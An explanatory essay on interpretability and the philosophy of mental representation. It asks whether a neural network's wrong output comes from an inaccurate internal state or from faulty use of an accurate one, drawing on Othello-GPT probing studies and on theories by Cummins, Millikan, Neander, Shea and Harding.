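# Misrepresentation versus faulty use of an accurate internal model in neural networks

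## Two ways for a network with an internal model to go wrong

A traveller looking for a bridge can miss it in two ways. The map may show the bridge a mile north of where it stands, so that even a traveller who follows it carefully reaches the water where there is no bridge. Or the map may be right, but the traveller holds it upside down, trusts a misleading signpost over it, or never looks at it.

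A neural network that has learned something like a map of its subject can go wrong in two ways. As the network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A pattern of activations at a given place in the network is an internal state, and some internal states track facts about the input, such as the colour of an object in a photograph or the position of a piece on a board. A wrong answer may come from an internal state that is wrong about the fact (misrepresentation) or from an error in the computation that follows an accurate state (faulty use).

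*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) distinguishes these two failures in models that answer questions about images. In its example, a model is shown a red traffic light and answers "green". Either the model's activations never carried the information that the light is red, or they carried it and the model failed to use it. The answer is the same in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from it alone what to repair. If the information is missing, the model needs a better visual encoder, the part that turns pixels into activations, but if the information is present and unused, the model needs better ways of finding and routing it.

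### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or moves in a game) and predicts the next one. At each position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head computes a weight for every earlier position, collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. Its units, or neurons, respond to particular combinations of information in the stream, and the block adds its result to the stream. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into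 a score for every possible next token.

Each part of a transformer only adds to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes there stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. The contrast between state and use therefore makes sense for a transformer, since one layer can write a correct fact to the stream and a later layer may or may not use it.

Researchers look for such facts with probes. A probe is a small model trained to predict a fact about the input from the activations of an already trained network. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in some form, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activations in the middle of a run and observing what happens to the output.

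### Othello-GPT

Much of the debate concerns one small transformer, Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in place. A player must place each new disc to trap a straight line of one or more of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out who holds each square from a list of moves requires replaying the game.

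Li and colleagues gave the network only the moves, without the rules, the colours or a picture of the board. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The network has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. The team trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. They trained another on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games between human experts, and kept the rest for validation. On unseen games, the top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain the result, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team removed one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, and with it a quarter of the game tree.

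To test whether the network keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. The error of nonlinear probes fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. The comparison with the untrained network matters because a nonlinear probe might compute the board by itself, a concern that the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises about this study. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this concern by showing that a linear probe was enough when each disc was labelled "mine" or "yours" from the standpoint of the player about to move.

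Li and colleagues also edited the board. They chose one square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different content. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the eighth, because later layers would otherwise use unedited activations. They then compared the network's resulting top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions from legal play and 0.06 over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach. The network's original predictions, scored against the same edited boards, would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors. The unreachable positions are the stronger evidence, since they cannot have appeared in training.

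This is the standard evidence that a network can contain a world model. A world model is an internal state, or a system of states, that mirrors the relevant structure of what the data describe and that the network uses to produce its outputs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first five layers mainly build a representation of the board, and that the sixth and seventh work out the legal moves from it, partly through neurons that each follow a short rule about a few squares.

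In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the same Othello games. With the full synthetic set, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, and a simple mapping brought the activations of different models close together. They take this as stronger evidence of a learned board than the earlier probes gave, although similarity between models does not by itself show that they share a representation of the board. However, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

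Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They fine-tuned Othello models on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and found that the models tended to treat two different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both. On this evidence, a model may keep only enough information about the board to list the legal moves.

The original findings have held up in more recent checks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran the released network on 1,000 random games and found that 99.94% of its moves were legal. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was right 99% of the time, compared with 81% for a predictor that knew who had placed each disc but ignored all colour changes. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, repeated the probing and editing on variants of the game with different rules. Still, Othello-GPT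 has only 25 million parameters and deals with a board of 64 squares. A researcher can always check a decoded board against the true one, but such a check is rarely possible for the subjects that a large language model deals with.

### Four combinations of state and use

Suppose it is Black's turn, A4 is empty, and the next two squares in line, B4 and C4, hold black discs. Black can't trap any white discs along this line, so A4 is illegal unless Black can trap some along another. The network can misrepresent B4, or it can make a mistake when it uses that representation to work out whether A4 is legal.

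| | Use is right | Use is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **State is right** | B4 registers as black and A4 gets a low score. The answer is right. | Faulty use: B4 registers as black, yet A4 gets a high score. |
| **State is wrong** | Misrepresentation: B4 registers as white, and A4 gets the high score that a white disc there would justify. | Both errors at once: the answer may be wrong, or the errors may cancel and leave it right. |

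As an example of the last cell, suppose the network wrongly represents B4 as white, and its later layers check for a line of the player's own discs when they should check for a line of the opponent's. They find no such line and correctly give A4 a low score. A test that counts illegal moves will miss both errors.

If the network reversed the colours in this way on every square of every game, it would be more natural to say that it followed an unusual code consistently than that it made two errors. In a milder case, the linear probes of 2022 did badly because they used the labels black and white, which the network's code did not make easy to read.

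A wrong state can also be harmless, even when the later layers work perfectly, if the mistake falls on squares that do not matter for the next move. Vafa and colleagues saw a version of this when they trained models to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but frequently still gave the correct set of legal moves.

Wrong answers are also hard to attribute to either an inaccurate internal model or faulty use of an accurate one. In Othello, a player who has no legal move must pass, and the input to Othello-GPT does not mark the pass. Garg found that the share of legal predictions drops to 98.67% after a pass. The network may have lost track of whose turn it is and swapped "mine" and "yours" in its internal board, or the board may be right and the later layers may be using it wrongly.

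### Three kinds of faulty use

Faulty use takes different forms, depending on what happens to the correctly represented state. The hypothetical Othello examples below use the same position as above. In each, the network correctly represents B4 as black but plays A4 anyway.

An unread state can be decoded by a probe but has no effect on the output in the task at hand. For example, the layers that score A4 might not use the state of B4 at all and might rely on the move number instead, because A4 is often legal at that stage of a game. A possible real case comes from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), which covers trials where a language model picked the wrong value from a set of candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the last layer still recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. However, this result does not rule out that the right value had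 some influence on the output but was outweighed.

If the state did push the output the right way but a competing signal was stronger, it was an outweighed state. In Othello-GPT, the representation of the black disc on B4 would correctly lower the score of A4, but a heuristic would raise it by more. A heuristic is a shortcut from surface features of the input to an output, right often enough for the network to have learned it. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes language models that encode the correct count of a repeated word until a single MLP block overwrites it with a fixed wrong number.

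A misread state affects the output, but through a wrong rule. The later layers might respond to whether B4 is occupied and C4 is black, but not to the colour of B4. The correct state would then raise the score of the illegal move. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes very small transformers in which a probe could decode the right answer almost perfectly, yet the output depended on the wrong slot of the input in up to 87% of the cases that could reveal the difference.

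Interventions can help to separate these kinds, since an edit to an unread state, for one, leaves the output where it was.

### Where the views part

People who accept these terms still disagree about how to apply them, starting with what determines a state's content. We need to know what a state is supposed to represent before we can call it wrong. One view ties content to the state's relation to the world, so a state can be accurate whether or not anything uses it. A competing view ties content to what the later parts of the network do with the state. On that view, the reversed colours are correct, and a state that the network always misuses in the same way seems to have a different content.

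When Li and colleagues edited the network's internal board, its predictions changed as expected, on average, over 2,000 cases. This does not show that the network used that board to produce any particular illegal move, or that it relies on the board as heavily without an edit as it does after one.

A third dispute is about where use of the model begins. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the inside of the network to scratch paper on which several layers gradually build a world model while several layers already use it. Suppose a neuron in the third layer applies a bad rule to a correct representation of the board and writes the wrong colour for one square. This is faulty use by the third layer, but it gives the fourth layer a misrepresentation of the board.

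The views also differ on what an error implies about whether a network has a world model. Chawla and colleagues define a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process behind the data. Under this definition, a perfect representation of the board would qualify even if no layer used it. If a world model must also help to produce the outputs, that representation does not qualify, and an illegal move that seemed to come from faulty use of a world model may have come from a network without one.

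## The view that a state can be accurate whether or not it is used

The philosopher Robert Cummins holds that a representation inside a mind or a machine can be accurate even when it is not being used, much as a map is still accurate when it is in a closed drawer.

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, starts from error because the theories of his day had trouble explaining it. On a simple causal theory, for example, a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a horse in poor light causes the state that cows usually cause. This looks like a mistake. But horses are now among the state's causes, so the theory implies that the state represents "cow or horse", which correctly describes the horse. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Cummins therefore works out what an error is before he asks what gives a state its content.

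### The chess machine

His main example is a chess program. It stores each position as a matrix with one entry per square, so POS(3,7) = K means the white king is in the third row and seventh column. The program has a king, a bishop and a knight against a lone black king. It has to avoid stalemate, a draw that occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move.

A subroutine called LOOK-AHEAD predicts that the black king will step into the corner. It tries out a reply with the white king and predicts Black's next move. To evaluate this sequence, it needs a matrix of the resulting position, P2, but it builds a matrix of a different position, P3. Unlike P2, P3 is a stalemate. LOOK-AHEAD reasons soundly from the matrix it has and rejects the king move, so the machine concedes a draw that it could have avoided.

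Cummins calls the position that the matrix describes its content, and the position that it should describe at that point in the program its target. A representational error is a mismatch between the two, as here, where the content is P3 and the target is P2. The program's design determines the target, because later steps will treat whatever matrix the program stores under "position after these moves" as a description of that position. The content does not depend on where the program stores the matrix, so the same matrix would be correct as a record of the current position in a game that had reached P3. Cummins argues that error is possible only because content and target can vary independently.

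In a variation that is not in the book, the machine builds the matrix of P2 correctly, but its stalemate rule is wrong. The rule counts any lone king on the edge of the board as stalemated, even if the king can still move. The black king in P2 stands on the edge, so the machine again rejects the move and concedes the draw. An observer who saw only the moves could not tell the two machines apart.

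On Cummins's account, only the original machine makes a representational error. In the variation, the matrix matches its target but the machine draws the wrong conclusion from it, so the matrix is a misread state. If the machine then stores the verdict "stalemate", that verdict is itself a misrepresentation, though the matrix is still accurate.

The two faults would show up differently over many games. A wrong matrix spoils everything the machine works out from it, such as which pieces are under attack, while a wrong stalemate rule spoils only judgements about stalemate, even when the matrix is perfect. Cummins makes the same point about people in the chapters that begin with *More about Error*. Sherlock Holmes reasons flawlessly but will name the wrong culprit if someone gives him false facts. An excellent planner with distorted memories of their parents may botch a wedding but plan well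 whenever the family's characters don't matter. Attributing the botched wedding to bad planning makes it hard to explain why the other plans work.

Success does not show that a representation was correct. Cummins notes that a machine may do well because it both misrepresents a move's consequences and wrongly rejects the move. He therefore does not define the target as whatever the system would have to represent to succeed.

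### Forced and unforced errors

Cummins calls a representational error forced if nothing in the system's scheme of representation could represent the target correctly. The Fahrenheit scale, for instance, can't represent ratios of temperature, since 80 degrees is not twice as hot as 40. An error is unforced if the scheme contains a correct representation but the system picks another, as when a zoologist who knows all about voles mistakes one for a mouse.

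Cummins separates both kinds of error from the inability to exploit a scheme that is good enough. His example is Galileo's use of areas to represent distances. The vertical side of a figure stands for time and the horizontal side for speed. If a body moves at constant speed, the figure is a rectangle, and its area (speed multiplied by time) gives the distance travelled. If the body accelerates steadily from rest, the figure is a right triangle, and the distance is half the final speed multiplied by the time. If the acceleration varies, the sloping side becomes a curve. The area still represents the distance accurately, but the geometry of Galileo's day had no way to compare such an area with others, so nobody could use the figure to work out the distance.

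The same division applies to the Othello position in which B4 holds a black disc and A4 is an illegal move. A network whose activations registered only whether a square was occupied would be forced into error about colours. A network that could register both colours, but registered B4 as white, would make an unforced error. A third network that registered B4 as black but still gave A4 a high score would make no representational error about B4. The first network needs a code that distinguishes the colours, the second needs to track the board better, and the third needs better later layers.

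Psychologists have had a similar dispute about why first-graders make systematic mistakes on arithmetic word problems. Followers of Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, hold that the children can't avoid these errors because they lack the concepts. Their opponents hold that the children have the concepts but make mistakes in processing. Cummins argues that this dispute makes sense only if what a child can represent is independent of what the child currently does with it.

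### Chess or "schess"

The chapter "Use and Error" turns this into an argument against theories that define content by use. Its main target is conceptual role semantics, which holds that a representation's content is the role it plays in the system's thinking, including the conclusions it leads to. In the chess machine, the P3 matrix's role includes leading the machine to reject the king move. If that role fixes what the matrix means, there is no independent reason to say that it means P3 and that the machine misapplied it. One could equally say that the machine plays a different game, which Cummins calls "schess", and plays it well. Any evidence of an error is then better evidence that the observer has misinterpreted the matrix.

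A defender might say that content depends on ideal rather than actual use. Cummins replies that this is circular, because we can't tell which uses fall short of the ideal until we know whether the machine is playing chess or schess. Defining ideal use as what the system would do without breakdowns or memory limits doesn't help either, because many errors come from sound routines working on incomplete or misleading information.

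Another proposal is that correct use is whatever use helped the system's ancestors to survive. Cummins answers with the example of a trout that hunts insects flying just above the water. Refraction makes the insects appear out of place, and the trout's jumping routine already compensates for this. If a trout with this routine represented the insects' true positions, the correction would send it to the wrong place, so a more accurate internal state would make its behaviour worse. Similarly, a field mouse that often mistakes crows for hawks may do better than one with a slower and more accurate system, because missing a hawk is far more harmful than reacting to a false alarm.

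Cummins admits that the distinction between content and use sometimes makes little difference. Suppose a calculator adds 19, 18 and 25 and gives 52 instead of 62 because it carries 10 where it should carry 20. We could equally well call it an adder that misrepresented the carry or a "shmadder" that worked correctly. The distinction becomes useful when several kinds of reasoning use the same representation, as in the case of the wedding planner.

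The argument works best against a theory on which every actual use of a state helps determine its content. It is weaker against theories on which only some uses count, such as the uses that explain why the state exists. Ruth Millikan, who holds a theory of this kind, says in her *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* that Cummins's criticisms of her rest on misstatements of her position.

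### Unexploited content

*Representation and Unexploited Content* (Cummins, Blackmon and colleagues, 2006) developed the idea behind the Galileo example. Unexploited content is content that a representation has but that the system containing it cannot currently use. A review of *Teleosemantics*, the volume in which the paper appeared, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a topographic map. Someone who does not understand how the map shows height can still use it to tell whether one village is north of another. The map also shows the villages' heights, but this person cannot read them.

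Suppose the reader then learns what contour lines mean and plans a route around a hill. The lesson changed the reader but not the map, so if the map represents the hill's height after the lesson, it is hard to deny that it did so before.

Cummins and his co-authors think that the brain is full of unused content, and must be, because natural selection can't favour a brain state for carrying useful content unless the state already carries it. Their opponents can reply that the state at first carried only information, or a useful correspondence with the world, which became content when the state acquired the function of carrying it. Cummins and his co-authors answer that this earlier correspondence is what explains cognition, whatever we call it. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this leaves misrepresentation underexplained, since a state that misrepresents something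 does not correspond to it. Cummins's 1996 book does offer an explanation, which is that a state can correspond to one thing and have another as its target.

The argument from selection is less convincing for neural networks, because training adjusts early and late layers together, so a state and its use can develop at the same time. The map example does not depend on this argument, and it is enough to make faulty use a separate category. If the map's content depended on what the reader could do with it, the map would represent no heights for that reader before the lesson, and the reader would walk into the hill for lack of information. If the map represented the heights all along, it was accurate and the reader failed to use it.

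On this view, a pattern of activations in a network can be accurate about B4 even if no later layer responds to it. Whether such an unread state counts as an internal model is also disputed.

### Structural similarity is cheap

Cummins holds that shared structure, rather than use, makes a state accurate. On his view, a representation is isomorphic to what it represents. Two structures are isomorphic if their parts can be paired one to one so that whenever parts of one are related, their partners in the other are related in a corresponding way. On a road map, for example, dots pair with towns, and "above" on the paper pairs with "north of" on the ground.

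The problem is that isomorphism is very easy to find. We can pair any 64 books with the squares of an Othello board, one book per square. We can then call a book "dark" if its square holds a black disc, and call two books "neighbours" if their squares touch. The books now have the same structure as the board, although nobody arranged them to match it. The same method works for any two collections of the same size, because the definition of isomorphism does not limit which relations count.

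Millikan presses this objection by arguing that what Cummins calls a representation is simply an isomorph, and that there are indefinitely many rules for projecting one thing onto another. Under a suitable rule, the matrix in the chess machine could represent any chess position. This threatens Cummins's account of error, because if the P3 matrix is also isomorphic to P2 under some rule, it matches its target and the machine made no mistake. Millikan asks what makes one rule the right one if neither how the program reads the matrix nor how it was designed to read it is allowed to settle this.

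She also finds it odd that, on Cummins's view, a map can be upside down relative to the mechanism that uses it and still count as correctly applied, even if the system breaks down as a result. Cummins would presumably accept this consequence, since the error is not in the map.

The question about readings is harder to answer. Cummins can say that a matrix belongs to a scheme that assigns each entry to a particular square. His account of forced error already assumes such schemes, and within the chess program's scheme the P3 matrix cannot stand for P2. Millikan agrees that a scheme would make content definite, but she takes a scheme to be the mapping the system is designed to use. On that view, content still depends on use at the level of the whole system, even if it doesn't depend on use on a particular occasion.

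The chess variation still works under this concession. The rest of the program reads the P2 matrix in the standard way, which settles the matrix's content even when the faulty stalemate rule misreads it. The case is weaker for content that nothing in the system has ever read. Cartographers' conventions fix what the contour lines on a paper map mean, even if its owner can't read them, but nobody sets such conventions for a network's internal states.

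### Gładziejewski's added conditions

Structural similarity may be too common to be enough for representation, even without contrived relations like "dark" books. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, gives the example of a thermostat's metal strip. The strip lengthens as the room warms, so the order of its lengths mirrors the order of the temperatures. Yet we can explain how the strip turns off the furnace without saying it represents anything. It passes on a cause, as a gun's firing pin does when someone pulls the trigger.

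One response is to require more than similarity. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a mechanism to count as representational, though he does not offer them as a definition:

- The state structurally resembles what it represents.
- It guides the system's actions, and their success depends on the resemblance.
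- It can do this without direct causal contact with the thing represented.
- The system can detect when the state is wrong.

He illustrates them with a toy car, an example that goes back to Cummins. The car has to drive along an S-shaped track. Inside the car, a rudder moves along an S-shaped groove and turns the steering wheel. The car gets through because the groove has the same shape as the track, and it would crash if the groove had another shape.

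Action guidance helps with the problem of too many isomorphisms. The groove resembles every S-shaped thing, but it guides the car along this track, and that singles out the track as what it represents. Resemblance and guidance are still not enough, since a key resembles its lock and opens the door because of this, yet we would not say that the key represents the lock. The third condition therefore requires that a representation can work without direct contact with its object. The simple car meets this condition only weakly, because the car as a whole touches the track, even though the groove and the steering wheel do not. The last condition requires that the system can register its own failures, for instance by detecting that an action based on the state has gone wrong.

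Facchin argues that these four conditions are too weak, because some simple detectors, such as the thermostat, meet them all. One might object that the thermostat does not use the similarity between lengths and temperatures, because it would work just as well with the lengths in a scrambled order, provided each length triggered the right response. Facchin replies that the order in time still matters, because the thermostat malfunctions unless the strip's states follow one another as the temperatures do. He concedes that such a similarity can be very thin. A defender could therefore require a richer one, but would then have to say how rich it must be.

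For Cummins, the added conditions have a drawback, because they make guiding action part of what it is to represent. Another variation on the car illustrates this. Suppose the groove matches the track exactly, but someone has connected the steering backwards, so that the car turns left wherever the groove bends right. For Cummins, the groove is accurate and the steering is at fault. Gładziejewski tentatively identifies content with the conditions under which the state would guide action successfully. This car would succeed on the mirror image of the track, so on his account the groove seems to represent that mirror image, and the same crash counts as a case of misrepresentation.

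## The view that a state's content depends on how it is used

If a state's content depends on what it would guide successfully, the toy car's backwards steering can never misuse an accurate groove. But suppose people kept copying the car's design because earlier cars, whose wheels turned the way the groove bends, stayed on the track. Then we can say that this car's steering is broken, because it does not do what led people to copy the design. The groove still represents the real track, and the car crashes because the steering uses the groove wrongly.

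Teleosemantic theories hold that what a state represents depends on the functions of the parts that produce or use it. Most define a part's function historically, as whatever earlier parts of the same type did that explains why such parts still exist. Millikan defends this definition in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that this definition allows for error because a part can have a function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete the hormone melatonin still has the function of secreting it.

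### Millikan's consumers

In Millikan's theory, a representation is a message that a producer forms and one or more consumers respond to. Natural selection or learning has fitted the producer and consumers to work together. For example, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. Producers and consumers can also be parts of one animal. When a small dark object moves past a frog, the frog's visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue responds to it.

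The content of the signal is whatever must be the case for the consumer to do its job in what Millikan calls the Normal way, which is how earlier consumers of that type did the job on the occasions that helped them survive and spread. Frogs still have the tongue mechanism because it fed earlier frogs. For the tongue to feed a frog, there had to be food in front of the frog when the signal occurred, so the signal means that there is frog food at that place and time. The frog also needed oxygen and gravity, but several of Millikan's interpreters exclude these from the content because they are present whether or not the signal occurs.

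A honeybee that has found nectar performs a waggle dance, and the direction and length of its run vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. Other bees use the run to determine where to fly. According to Millikan, the rule that correctly pairs each run with a location is the one that explains how earlier bees found nectar by following dances. This is her answer to the problem that a state resembles too many things, since only one such rule explains why bees still dance. The rule also gives content to dances that no bee has performed before.

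If a bee's dance points north when the nectar is to the south, the dance misrepresents where the nectar is. But if the dance correctly points north and a bee with a damaged sense of direction flies south, the dance is accurate and the bee has used it wrongly. That bee's flight doesn't change what the dance means, because the meaning depends on how earlier bees flew. For the same reason, Cummins's complaint that a chess machine might just as well be playing "schess" has much less force here.

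On Millikan's theory, if bees had always flown opposite to the run and found nectar that way, a run to the south would mean nectar to the north. Faulty use is therefore a departure from the way consumers behaved when their behaviour succeeded.

### Neander's producers

Suppose someone rolls a small dark pellet past a frog, and the frog shoots out its tongue. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual signal is wrong because the pellet is not food. On Karen Neander's theory, the signal's content depends instead on the function of the system that produces it. According to a review of her work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the frog's visual system has the function of responding to certain visual features of bugs, so the signal means something like "small dark moving thing", which is true of the pellet.

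In "Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning" (1995), Neander objects that Millikan's theory assigns contents that are too specific. An infected fly would not have nourished the frog, and a nearby crow might have eaten the frog. The frog's signal would therefore have to mean that there is uninfected food with no crow near it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan replies that nothing reaching the frog's eyes carries information about infections or crows, so the visual system can't have the function of producing signals that match such conditions. This reply makes content depend partly on the producer. Millikan rejects the common reading of her theory on which the consumer alone fixes content.

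Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu raises a similar worry. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation makes some of them respond to red and enjoy it. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, and so happen to avoid the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only for this reason. The new brain state helped the kimu because it correlated with places free of predators, so on Millikan's theory it does not represent red, though it is natural to say that it does.

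The two theories also disagree about which failures are misrepresentations. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Jacqueline Harding (2023) notes that theorists in Neander's tradition usually deny that an unfavorable environment can cause misrepresentation. On their view, the visual system would have to malfunction, for instance by sending the signal when a large leaf is lying still. Josefa Toribio, by contrast, allows that a system can misrepresent without malfunctioning.

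If Neander is right about the pellet, the frog has not made faulty use of the signal either, since its tongue responded as frogs' tongues always have. The frog goes hungry even though the state is accurate and its use is normal. Garg found that Othello-GPT's moves are less often legal after a pass, and this may be a similar failure. Suppose an early layer computes whose turn it is by checking whether the number of moves so far is even, which works until a player passes. The later layers need information about whose turn it is, so a consumer theory gives the state the content "Black to move", which is false after the pass. On a producer theory, the state means "an even number of moves so far", which is still true. On either theory, an engineer would have to fix the failure by making the early layer sensitive to passes.

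Fred Dretske found that an appeal to function may not settle such disputes. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to the oxygen-free mud they need to survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets are then misrepresenting if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but are correct if their function is to indicate local magnetic north. Earlier bacteria benefited from both kinds of indication, because their magnets indicated the mud by indicating north.

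### Shea and the map in the hippocampus

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) applies the idea of use to structural representations, which represent by sharing structure with their objects. Shea agrees with Cummins that shared structure can give a state its content, but adds that it does so only if the system exploits that structure to perform its task functions. A task function is, roughly, a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised.

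His main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region containing place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so the links between cells mirror the layout of the places. Before the rat sets out, activity can spread from the cell for its present location, through the cells for places in between, to the cell for a food source, and this lets the rat compare routes. The links help to fix what this map of cells represents because the process that chooses a route responds to them, and because their match with the real layout explains why the rat takes a short route.

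Suppose each cell's position in the brain tissue happened to match the height above sea level of the place where it fires. If nothing in the rat responded to the cells' positions, this correspondence would be unexploited, and on Shea's account the cells would not represent height. Cummins's account allows for such unexploited content.

Shea's view still allows for faulty use. The links between a rat's cells may match the layout perfectly, while the process that compares routes sometimes chooses the longer one. The map is still accurate, because the same process usually exploits the match successfully.

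Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that Shea ties representation too closely to success. His example is a driver who reliably gets lost despite having a good map of Toronto, because he lines up its compass rose the wrong way round and turns right only half the time that he should according to the map. If representation required success, we would have to say he has no map, which Yetman considers obviously false.

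The objection is less convincing for a state inside a brain or a network, because no mapmakers' conventions fix its content. If such a state has only ever led to failure, its history would give no reason to think it is accurate but misused rather than wrong. But a state that once helped a network succeed could keep its content after further training damaged the layers that read it. Shea can then describe the failure as Yetman does.

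### Training in place of selection

A network has no ancestors that survived by reading their activations correctly, so a teleosemantic theory needs something other than natural selection to give the network's states their functions. Many such theories already allow this. David Papineau and Dretske accept that learning can give a state its function, and Justin Garson argues that a process can do so by keeping some structures and discarding others, even if nothing reproduces.

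The obvious substitute in a network is gradient descent, the usual training method. It calculates how a small change to each weight (an adjustable number in the network) would affect the error on some examples, then changes every weight slightly to reduce that error. This resembles learning from feedback more than natural selection, because it does not create rival versions and keep the best. But the resulting states are still there because of their effects, which is what the historical definition of function requires.

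Gradient descent also gives some support to the claim that content depends on consumers. Suppose a weight *w* in an early layer affects the error *L* only through an activation *h*. Then

d*L*/d*w* = (d*L*/d*h*) × (d*h*/d*w*).

If nothing after *h* responds to it, changing *h* does not affect the error. The first factor is then zero, so the whole product is too, and the error produces no change in *w*. Training can therefore shape an activation to carry a fact only if something later in the network already responds to that activation. An activation that nothing later responds to may still carry the fact, either as a side effect or because it did so from the start.

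This leads to a hard case for theories that define faulty use as a departure from normal use. Suppose a probe on Othello-GPT finds a state that accurately tracks how many discs each player has. The count does not determine which moves are legal, and suppose that no later layer has ever read it. Suppose also that the network often plays legal but losing moves. On Millikan's theory, the count is not a representation and has no normal use to depart from, because it has never had a consumer. The losing moves therefore come from neither misrepresentation nor faulty use, since the network was trained to play legal moves and does so. The case is hard because someone who wants to win games with the network could naturally describe it as having an accurate count and failing to use it.

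Cummins's objection to ideal use applies again if we try to avoid this result by giving the network a broader function. A large language model learns to predict text of nearly every kind, so one might say that its function is to predict text as well as it can, and that it falls short whenever it doesn't use a state that would have helped. But this compares the network with an ideal use, whereas a historical theory requires that the state actually helped with some predictions during training. A state that no other part of the network ever read didn't help with any.

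It is also unclear which parts of a language model's history should count. Harding notes that developers often train a model first on a large body of text and then on narrower tasks, with a different measure of success at each stage. Models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, and Harding leaves open whether this stabilises a function.

The appeal to history also has a practical drawback. Most teleosemantic theorists accept that two physically identical systems can represent different things if their histories differ, so an engineer with a network's weights but no record of its training might be unable to tell whether an error was a misrepresentation.

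### Harding's three criteria

Harding avoids some of these difficulties by stipulating the task. A task, in her framework, is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. A pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs, relative to that task, if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
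- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding does not offer these as a strict definition, since philosophers will fill them in differently. Her aim is to make them testable. For the first criterion, let *Z* be the property and *h* the activations. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

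where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know *h*. The expected error of a probe, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If a probe does well on new inputs, then, the activations must carry the information.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers edit the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about that property, while probes for other properties barely change. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the edit. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural leaves both at 50%, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the edit has changed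 something else.

To test for misrepresentation, a researcher edits the activations towards the correct representation. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT, an older language model, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activations so that the probes' output shifts towards "noun". If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original state counts as misrepresenting the word.

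The test works less well when later layers misread a correct state. Harding describes misrepresentation as the later part of the system interpreting the activations as meaning something false, which would seem to include a correct state that the later layers read by a wrong rule. But if the probes already give the right answer, the edit has nothing to correct, so the test will not find a misrepresentation. The test comes closer than the description to separating a wrong state from faulty use. But it does so by using the probes as stand-ins for the later layers, which is questionable when those layers are suspected of being faulty.

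*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts Harding's criteria for interpretability research in general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a small network, where a state that does not distinguish between two inputs helps explain a wrong label.

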